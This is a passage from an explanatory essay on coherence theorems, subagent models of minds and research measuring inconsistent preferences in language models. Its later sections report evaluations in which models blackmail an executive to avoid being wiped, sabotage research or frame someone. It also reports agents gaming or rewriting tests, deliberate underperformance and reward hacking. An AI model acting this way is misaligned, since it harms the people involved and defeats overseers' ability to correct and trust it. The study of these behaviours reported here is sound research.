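In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, rejected the first step of this argument. Thornley went through the results that others had cited for it and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that the four conditions are equivalent to maximising expected utility, but it doesn't mention losses or exploitation, so it leaves open whether an agent that breaks a condition will suffer for it.

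Some of the other results, known as Dutch book arguments, do concern sure losses, but they limit only an agent's beliefs about probability, not its preferences. For example, someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain might pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if it rains and the other worth a dollar if it doesn't. He would pay $1.20 and get back a dollar whether or not it rains. Another result, the Complete Class Theorem, links dominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

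Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent might have to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefer neither. If it were exactly indifferent, it would prefer the egg once a dollar was added. If it still prefers neither, it has a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. The gap can remain even when the agent has to choose, because it can pick arbitrarily.

Such an agent can avoid being exploited by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. For example, a trader might offer it the album for the egg and a dollar. It has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. If the trader then offers the egg alone for the album, its preferences also allow that trade, which would leave it with the egg and no dollar. But they don't force it to make both trades, and under the rule it would refuse the second, because the egg alone is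 worse than the egg and a dollar it gave up earlier.

An agent that plans ahead can follow the rule without acting against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because B is worse than A, so the agent must take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that had planned ahead would have taken A in the first place. Thornley concludes that an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid every pump designed to exploit them. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't settle the matter either.

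Many readers of *There are no coherence theorems* disliked the post's title. One said that by the same reasoning there would be no impossibility theorems about voting, since Kenneth Arrow's theorem also depends on assumptions that someone could reject. This is a fair complaint about the word "theorem", but the safety argument still needs a reason to expect advanced agents to meet the assumptions of a coherence theorem. The theorem can't provide that reason, because it starts from those assumptions. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

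A better objection is that Thornley's defence takes a lot of computation. The agent has to know which trades are coming, predict its own later choices and reason backwards from them. Ten offers that it can accept or refuse allow up to 1,024 sequences of choices, and twenty allow more than a million. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes looking ahead as very demanding for both people and simulated agents. An agent that can't look far enough ahead may lose money, though Thornley would blame its limited foresight rather than its preferences.

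### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI safety, had already described a mind that needs no foresight to avoid being led through trades that leave it worse off. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushrooms on its pizza to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either alone. If it has one of the two, it won't trade it for the other. No single utility scale fits these preferences. If mushrooms were worth more, the agent would give up pepperoni for them, and if the two were worth the same, it would swap them freely.

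A committee of two *subagents*, parts of a mind with their own goals, fits it easily. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Value to the pepperoni member | Value to the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a trade only if it leaves neither member worse off. It will move from plain to either topping, and from either topping to both, but one member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushrooms and the other vetoes the reverse. If both members also value money, no series of trades can return the committee to its original pizza with less money, because at least one of the trades would make a member worse off.

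The home buyer could stop the money pump in the same way. Her preferences form a circle when she follows the majority of her three concerns. If she gave each concern a veto, she would keep the home she had, because every move is worse on at least one of them. Her concerns would conflict as much as before, but she would no longer lose money.

Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't go in circles, as long as the number of possibilities is finite, though some preferences need more than two members. He also extends the idea to agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their current state. His main example is a financial market. It's very hard to exploit, but it generally has no single utility function, because what it will buy depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, and that depends on past trades. He suggests that people are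 similar, with many subagents negotiating over what to do.

The proof doesn't show that people contain such subagents. A committee can represent the pizza agent's choices, but the same choices might come from a single process that keeps what it has unless an alternative is clearly better. Committees are a useful description of behaviour, but we would need separate evidence that a particular brain or program has parts that match the members.

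### The gains that a veto gives up

Wentworth later criticized his own argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell in 2023. They point out that a committee whose members each have a veto can miss something that every member wants. In their example, John and David share a mushroom pizza, and both would prefer pepperoni. The only trades on offer are mushroom for anchovy, which John vetoes, and anchovy for pepperoni, which David vetoes, so they stay with mushroom.

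They could do better by signing a contract beforehand, in which each gives up one veto. Suppose the pizzas are worth the following to them:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 0 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

If there is a 90% chance that the offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, the contract gives John an expected 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, compared with 2 for staying put. David expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3, or 2.1, compared with 0 without it, so both should sign. If subagents keep making such deals until no more are worth making, the mind as a whole will behave as if it had one utility function. This is the strongest reason to expect that a capable mind will become coherent, because the subagents gain by merging even if there is no trader to exploit them.

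In reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the trouble comes from the "myopic veto rule", under which the agent judges each trade as if it were the last. An agent with gaps in its preferences could look ahead, see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, and accept both trades without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two. So the example gives the agent a reason to plan, but not necessarily to fill every gap.

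In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that a good optimiser would avoid preferences like a market's, because they make it pass up guaranteed gains. The other answers that real systems often avoid throwing money away, but far fewer take every guaranteed gain. Evolution or competition may quickly eliminate an agent that others can exploit, while one that misses some opportunities can survive for a long time.

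Contracts also need enforcement. Once they have swapped mushroom for anchovy, David has the pizza he likes best, and would gain by breaking the deal and vetoing pepperoni. People have trouble holding parts of themselves to such promises, which is why a smoker who wants to quit throws away the cigarettes instead of relying on willpower the next day. A program that could rewrite itself might delete David's veto. An artificial mind may therefore be able to settle its conflicts more permanently than a person can, if it can change itself reliably and its developers let it.

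### Consistent behaviour from conflicting parts

Even if all advanced agents did become coherent, they could still have inner conflict. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to the whole agent's choices and puts no conditions on how the agent arrives at them.

David Haig asked why some decisions take effort, when a computer that maximised fitness would calculate the value of each option and pick the highest. He and Trivers both thought that conflict between genes might be part of the answer. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, the philosopher David Spurrett objects that such a conflict need not make anyone's behaviour inconsistent. In mice, a gene active only when it comes from the father promotes growth, and another active only when it comes from the mother breaks down the growth factor. Their effects largely cancel out, and the mouse has one definite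 size. Similarly, a father's genes might favour more crying in a baby and a mother's genes less, but the baby would still have one tendency to cry.

The same is true of the woman who craves a cigarette and refuses it. If she refuses every time, an observer who saw only her choices would find them consistent. The money pump gives her no reason to get rid of the craving, though she may want to for her own comfort.

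### When limits favour conflict

Conflict between the parts of a mind isn't always wasteful. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) prove mathematically that, under natural physical limits, the best possible decision-making system for a single purpose can consist of "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Conflict can therefore arise even where natural selection acts only on the success of the whole. In Trivers's explanation, by contrast, the parts conflict because they serve genes with different interests.

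An invented example shows how limits might have this effect. A rabbit has one purpose, to survive, and must decide whether to enter a clearing. Eating improves its chances by 2 points if there is a little food and by 8 if there is a lot. A predator lowers them by 1 point if it is far away and by 5 if it is near.

| | Predator far away | Predator near |
|---|---|---|
| A little food | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
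| A lot of food | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

Suppose that one part of the rabbit's brain can detect only food and another can detect only predators, and that each can only push the muscles forwards or backwards. The best design makes each part push exactly as hard as the food or the danger warrants. The rabbit then enters the clearing unless there is little food and a predator is near, which is the right choice in all four cases. But the two parts oppose each other every time. Neither can yield at the right times because it lacks the other's information, so if the food detector could switch off the danger detector, the rabbit would eat more but die sooner.

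A brain with one part that took in everything would have no such conflict. But if it had to learn a separate response to every combination of four considerations, each at ten levels, it would have 10,000 responses to learn. Four separate parts would have only 40 levels to learn between them. More computing power helps, but each further consideration multiplies the number of combinations by ten. A system can often avoid this growth by finding a simple formula, and a single part could add up the rabbit's pros and cons if it received them all. The case for separate parts is strongest where it is hard to bring the information together or to learn the right formula.

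Livnat and Pippenger showed that a mind designed for one purpose can have conflict among its parts. They didn't show that most good designs have such conflict, or that any of them behave inconsistently.

Specialised parts don't have to conflict, either. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) compares ways of organising decision-makers that can each process only a limited amount of information. Across a wide range of objectives and limits, the best arrangements generally had specialists at the bottom and coordinators above them. This is evidence that dividing up the work helps, and a mind could divide it among parts that all pursue the same objective.

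Inconsistent preferences might also protect an agent against internal reward hacking, in which part of a system drives up the signal of success without achieving anything. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* discusses this speculation, but nobody has shown that the protection works in practice. The rule in Eurisko that put its own name on other rules' discoveries did something like reward hacking, and a rival part competing for the same credit might have exposed it.

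### Advisers that disagree

Evolution could also leave a mind with conflicting parts because the conflict does no harm. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, by the economists Bisin and Iantchev (2010), compares two kinds of mind. In the unitary kind, every part connects to every other, so a change anywhere alters what the creature does. In the modular kind, two parts each propose an action independently, and a third carries out whichever proposal is closer to its own preferred action.

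Suppose the best policy is to store food for the winter, and a mutation makes one adviser recommend eating it all now. The other adviser and the third part still recommend storing it, so the creature does. The same mutation in a unitary mind would have moved its behaviour away from the best policy. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment, a population with modular minds grows faster in the long run than one with unitary minds, because it withstands harmful mutations better. Selection doesn't remove the bad adviser, because its advice doesn't change what the creature does.

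In one numerical example, 63% of the population ended up with advisers that disagreed, but almost everyone still did the right thing. The parts of a mind can therefore conflict without causing any conflict in its behaviour.

The result is different when the environment changes. Bisin and Iantchev assume that a unitary mind uses more energy but responds more precisely to small changes. The modular mind still wins if it is precise enough, but loses if it is very imprecise. When their example switched between two environments every generation, 78% of the population had conflicting advisers, and between 45% and 90% chose an action that was not the best at the time. Some individuals had the right policy for each environment in their minds, yet took the same mediocre compromise in both. Because some members were always ready for the next change, the variety helped the population, though not the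 individuals with the wrong policy.

Much of this argument depends on heredity. Copying software doesn't introduce random mutations, and a developer can test an adviser and delete it if it is useless. The argument is stronger for networks that developers keep retraining, since an adjustment meant to improve one ability can damage another. A second, partly independent way of reaching the right answer would then be useful, even if the two sometimes disagreed.

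### Four needs in one body

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to test the value of conflicting parts. Their agent lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It had to maintain four internal levels, comparable to an animal's levels of water and sugar. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent could see only its own levels and the squares around it. Moving to a square with a resource raised the matching level, but while the agent stayed near one resource, the other levels ran down.

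The researchers measured its total need, or drive, with the formula

D = √(g₁⁴ + g₂⁴ + g₃⁴ + g₄⁴)

where each g is the gap between a level and its target. The agent's reward at each step was the amount by which D fell. Suppose the gaps are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so that D is √82, or about 9.06. Reducing the largest gap from 3 to 2 would lower D to √17, or about 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. Closing the gap of 1 completely would lower D only to 9, for a reward of about 0.06. The fourth powers make the most urgent need count for far more than the others.

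Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs with the same total number of parameters. One was a single network that learned from the combined reward. The other had four networks, each rewarded only for reducing its own gap. Every network received the same information and estimated how much future reward each possible move would bring. The four-network agent added up its four estimates for each move and normally took the move with the highest total.

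Here is how the choice might go with only two networks, one for water and one for food:

| Move | Water network | Food network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the water | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Towards the food | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Between the two | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The modular agent heads in a direction between the two, although neither of its networks rates that move highest. Its needs stay in conflict until it acts. A single network has to meet the same competing needs, but the reward formula combines them before the network learns anything.

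The modular agent learned faster and needed less help to explore. Learning agents usually have to make many random moves at first, or they may settle for the first tolerable routine they find. The researchers varied this initial period from one step to 10,000. The single network did better with more random moves, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with a random period of just one step, after which only 1% of its moves were random. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the agent's networks replaced random exploration. When thirst drives the agent to the water, the food network also learns about a part of the grid where it would never have steered the agent.

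The researchers also fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced, from step 15,000, halfway through the run, until the end. The single network lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover. The modular agent kept them steady, even though all four of its networks also received the reading of 20.

One possible reason is the drive formula. A level stuck at 20 is 15 above its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If that number stays in the formula, reducing another gap from 2 to 1 lowers D by only about 0.03, whereas it would lower D by 3 if the other gaps were all zero. The single network would therefore get almost no reward for looking after its remaining needs. The modular agent's other three networks would be unaffected, because each has a separate reward. So the result may reflect a weakness in this formula, and a single network with a different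 one might have done better.

The grid is a simple environment, with four needs and resources that never run out. A follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in various simulated environments, and modular agents still did well as the number of needs grew. Both studies support the claim that conflict among the parts can make the whole better at its overall task. Neither suggests that inconsistent behaviour helps the whole, since the researchers judged the agents by how steadily they kept every level near its target.

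Adding up the estimates has a flaw, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described in 2003. Each network learns to value a move as if it alone would choose all the moves that follow. Suppose an agent stands between a water hole and a berry bush and has time to reach only one of them. Reaching either is worth 10 to its own network and nothing to the other, and a reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much. The water network values waiting at 9, as if the agent would go to the water next, and the food network also values it at 9, as if the agent would go to the bush. Waiting therefore scores 18, while going to either place scores 10. The agent waits, faces the same totals at the next step, and keeps waiting until it is too late to reach either.

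Here, conflict among the parts spoils the behaviour of the whole. Russell and Zimdars remedied this by having each network learn from the moves the agent actually makes, instead of those that network would have chosen. If the agent would in fact go to the water next, the water network values waiting at 9 and the food network values it at 0, so the agent does better to set off at once. The food network still rates the bush higher than the water, but the disagreement no longer keeps the agent from drinking.

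## How much conflict is measured in trained models

Dulberg and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated agent four competing needs. Developers of language models seldom try to create conflict, but both stages of training can introduce it.

Pretraining text comes from people who disagree about religion, politics and much else, and a model that learns to predict all of them has to represent all their views. Post-training then rewards several aims at once. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to get her new checkout page through its automated tests by tonight. One test keeps failing because the page sends customers' card numbers unencrypted, and the agent could delete that test. Training for task success favours deleting it so that the rest pass, while training for harmlessness favours keeping it to protect the customers. Training for helpfulness gives the agent reasons to do either, because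 the owner wants the page tonight but doesn't want her customers' card numbers stolen.

If the agent always kept the test and told the owner why, nobody could tell from its behaviour that its training had given it conflicting tendencies. Researchers can measure a conflict only if it affects the model's choices, reasoning or internal activity.

### Fitting one scale to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices were consistent with one another. They showed 23 language models many pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which outcome in each pair the model preferred. For each model, they then looked for a single utility scale that would account for its choices.

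Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, in the shape of a bell curve. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the standard function for turning a position on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot averages 1.0, the property right averages 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.6 / 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 73% of the time.

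The better such a scale predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are. The predictions improved steadily as models grew. Circular preferences, like the home buyer's in the previous chapter, also became rarer. The largest models showed them in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option highest on their own scale more than 60% of the time.

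No developer is likely to have wanted some of these coherent preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked outright. So its choices can be consistent with each other but not with what it says about them.

A single scale also doesn't rule out conflict over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbola, the curve Ainslie used to explain weak will. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. GPT-4o wasn't waiting for money, so it may only have answered as people do, but an agent that acted on those answers could reverse its own plans.

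### Order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore choose each option 50% of the time and look indifferent. Pooling is a sensible way to find preferences that survive a change of order, but it leaves unmeasured the inconsistency caused by order, which can still affect users because they normally ask once, in one order.

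The inconsistency can be large. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that all six models it tested, several of them now old, chose substantially different options when the researchers reordered a multiple-choice list. Paraphrasing the prompt mostly made no difference. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found a stronger effect of wording. It used 50 versions of a request to choose between two names, cities or numbers, and a preference could appear or disappear depending on the version. Versions phrased as commands seemed to favour the first option. Wording may have mattered more in this study because there is little reason to prefer one number over another, so a small influence can determine the choice.

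### Improving one of the options

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) sets a harder test, using outcomes from the same collection. If someone prefers A to B, they should still prefer A to B after A gets better. The researchers wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive, with the original in the middle. In a made-up example, the least attractive version might be a country where people can criticise the government only at home, and the most attractive might be one where they can do so in any newspaper. Each model chose between every version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

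The 100 outcomes and 30 comparisons made 3,000 of these tests per model. The average pass rate was 59.5%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning before answering helped more than size did, and the middle-sized model beat the largest. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60% of the tests, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning on. These results don't fit the claim that coherence simply grows with capability. However, the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to copy larger ones.

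When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. In the worst case, then, a model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but prefers B to the improved A, a cycle that a money pump exploits. But a model can also fail the test without circular preferences, for example by choosing A over B 90% of the time and the improved A over B 85% of the time.

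The test can also be too easy to pass. A model that always chose B, however good A became, would get a perfect score because its rate of choosing A would stay at zero and so never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the flattest curves, so part of its apparent coherence may come from ignoring improvements in A.

With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the tests about life and species, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that general imprecision can't explain this gap because it should affect every topic equally. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible and fits the idea that conflict enters through pretraining, but imprecision could also explain the gap, because it changes choices most often when two options are close. If models rank saving lives far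 above nearly everything else, small fluctuations would rarely change their choices on that topic, but could easily change a choice between two modest gains in freedom.

### Preferences that do not motivate

Motives can conflict only if a model has them, and a preference that a model states may not be a motive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, using a fitted scale that predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low on that model's own scale.

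Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better entries, since they won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the writer to try hard. A person who cared which of two charities got the money would probably try harder for one of them.

The entries did get worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. They beat entries with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. The model may be compromising between helpfulness and harmlessness by doing the work badly, or a disturbing sentence in the prompt may simply distract it. Either way, an aversion to harm is a better candidate for a motive that affects behavior than most of the preferences on these scales.

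### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. A system with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, while a "hot mess" should fail in a different way on each attempt. Statisticians separate the two with the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far the individual answers spread around their own average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance its *incoherence*:

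incoherence = variance / error

Here are four imaginary models that each try the same problem four times. The correct answer is 10.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10, 12, 10, 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The third model has half the bias of the second and the same variance, so it is both more accurate and more incoherent. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied the same idea using a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

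Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

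By contrast, raising the limit on how long a model could think slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think a higher limit gives a model more chance to correct itself. When an attempt runs long under the same limit, the model may instead have lost track of the problem.

As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions became somewhat more random, though that trend was noisy. The researchers saw a clearer pattern in small networks that they trained to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to stay on course over many steps.

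These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged over the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model's average choices can become more orderly while its individual attempts at hard problems remain erratic.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they used tasks with well-defined targets, and they warn that systematic error could outweigh random error where training rewards the wrong thing. The OpenAI agents that coordinated their cheating in 2026, for example, failed systematically.

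Incoherence in this sense is also a poor measure of inner conflict. A student who guesses at random gives highly variable answers without any inner conflict. Measuring variance would also miss the conflict in a woman who craves a cigarette but refuses it every time.

### The answer that kept coming back

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic describes a more direct sign of conflict. During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers to a problem, a behaviour Anthropic calls "answer thrashing" and had also seen in Opus 4.5.

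In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly calculated 24 but kept writing 48. It noticed this, complained in capital letters that it had done it again, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then calculated 24 once more, but gave 48 as its final answer.

The cause was an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem gave 48, so training had rewarded the model for that answer. Anthropic traced the model's "48" to a feature, a pattern of activity that promotes one particular output. This feature was already active while the model was processing the question. A tool that describes activations in words described them as recognition of a classic problem whose standard answer was 48.

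Another feature, associated with panic and anxiety, was active during thrashing, and one for frustration was active in some episodes. Thrashing is closer to cognitive dissonance than anything in the experiments with GPT-4o, because the model acted against its own conclusion, noticed, and had an active internal representation of distress. But the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress, so it may have reflected difficulty more than contradiction. Anthropic also did not show that the state pushed the model to settle on one answer, as discomfort does in Festinger's theory.

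Thrashing seems to happen mainly during training. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect it to be common there. It also had another model rate about 2,400 test conversations for "internal conflict", meaning signs of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5. The ratings depend on the model's visible behavior, so they would miss a conflict that was resolved without any outward sign.

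### An assigned goal against a constitution

Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, a document that sets out the character and values Claude should have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the constitution's principles clash with a goal in the model's instructions. In one scenario, much like the blackmail test in the first chapter, the model was instructed to serve American interests, and an executive was about to have it wiped. Models that resorted to blackmail often acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning, then decided that the goal mattered more. This is a much clearer motive conflict than the triangle, because the model weighed two aims that favoured different actions.

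Across three tests, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. This average doesn't show how much the model's behavior varied between attempts at the same scenario. It might have misbehaved in about a fifth of the attempts at every scenario, or in every attempt at about a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest.

The researchers then tried to settle the conflict through further training. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also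 behaved better in a broader audit of situations unlike the original tests.

Training on close copies of a test can leave the underlying problem in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of these blackmail scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone when tested on the scenarios themselves. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

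The AI's name could also affect which side won. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on how pretraining taught it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story, and in much science fiction AIs act badly. They therefore trained experimental models on documents about the constitution and on new stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

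Even after this training, models had not fully taken on the character. They gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought, and the gap was present even in Opus 4.5. Models may be able to recite Claude's values more readily than they can apply them, as is often true of new employees and a company's values. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in a piece on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

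### Motive, knowledge or noise

A model may waver because its aims conflict, because its information conflicts, or because of randomness in word selection. The triangle example shows how to tell these causes apart. Random slips would have produced 42 or 84 as readily as 48, but the model kept giving 48, so noise alone can't explain the error.

It is harder to say whether the model believed the answer was 48 or wanted to give that answer. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common kind of knowledge conflict, in which what a model remembers from training disagrees with the text in front of it. Thrashing looks much like this, with 48 in the model's memory and 24 in its own written working. Researchers could check by telling the model that the answer key for this problem now gives 36. If the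 model had memorised 48, it would still tend towards that answer, but if it wanted to satisfy the grader, it would tend towards 36. Anthropic found that the model had 48 ready before it did any working, which favours memory, even though the model learned that answer through reward.

Inconsistent knowledge should also respond to information. The models that Qi and Lerman tested mostly softened overstated health claims when they saw evidence against them, and the largest of the four was the easiest to persuade. Zhou and colleagues found that they could settle some knowledge conflicts by making a model rely more on the text it had been given, without needing to change its aims. In Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on one set of conflicting questions from 47% to 65%.

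A motive is more flexible, because an agent acting on it can find another route to the same result. If the shop owner's agent deletes the security test because it believes the test is faulty, showing it an unencrypted card number should change its mind. If it deletes the test because it has learned to make tests pass, the card number may make no difference, and forbidding deletion may lead it to rewrite the test so that it always passes instead.

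When two aims are almost equally strong, the randomness in how a model picks each word may decide which one wins. A single attempt then looks arbitrary, but the rate over many attempts changes with the strength of the aims, as the rate of blackmail did when researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to a question steadily reduces the random part of the error. A model that blackmails someone in 22% of attempts at the same scenario would never do so if it did whatever it had done in most of a large number of trial runs. But an agent in the real world often gets only one attempt, and it can't take back an email it has sent.
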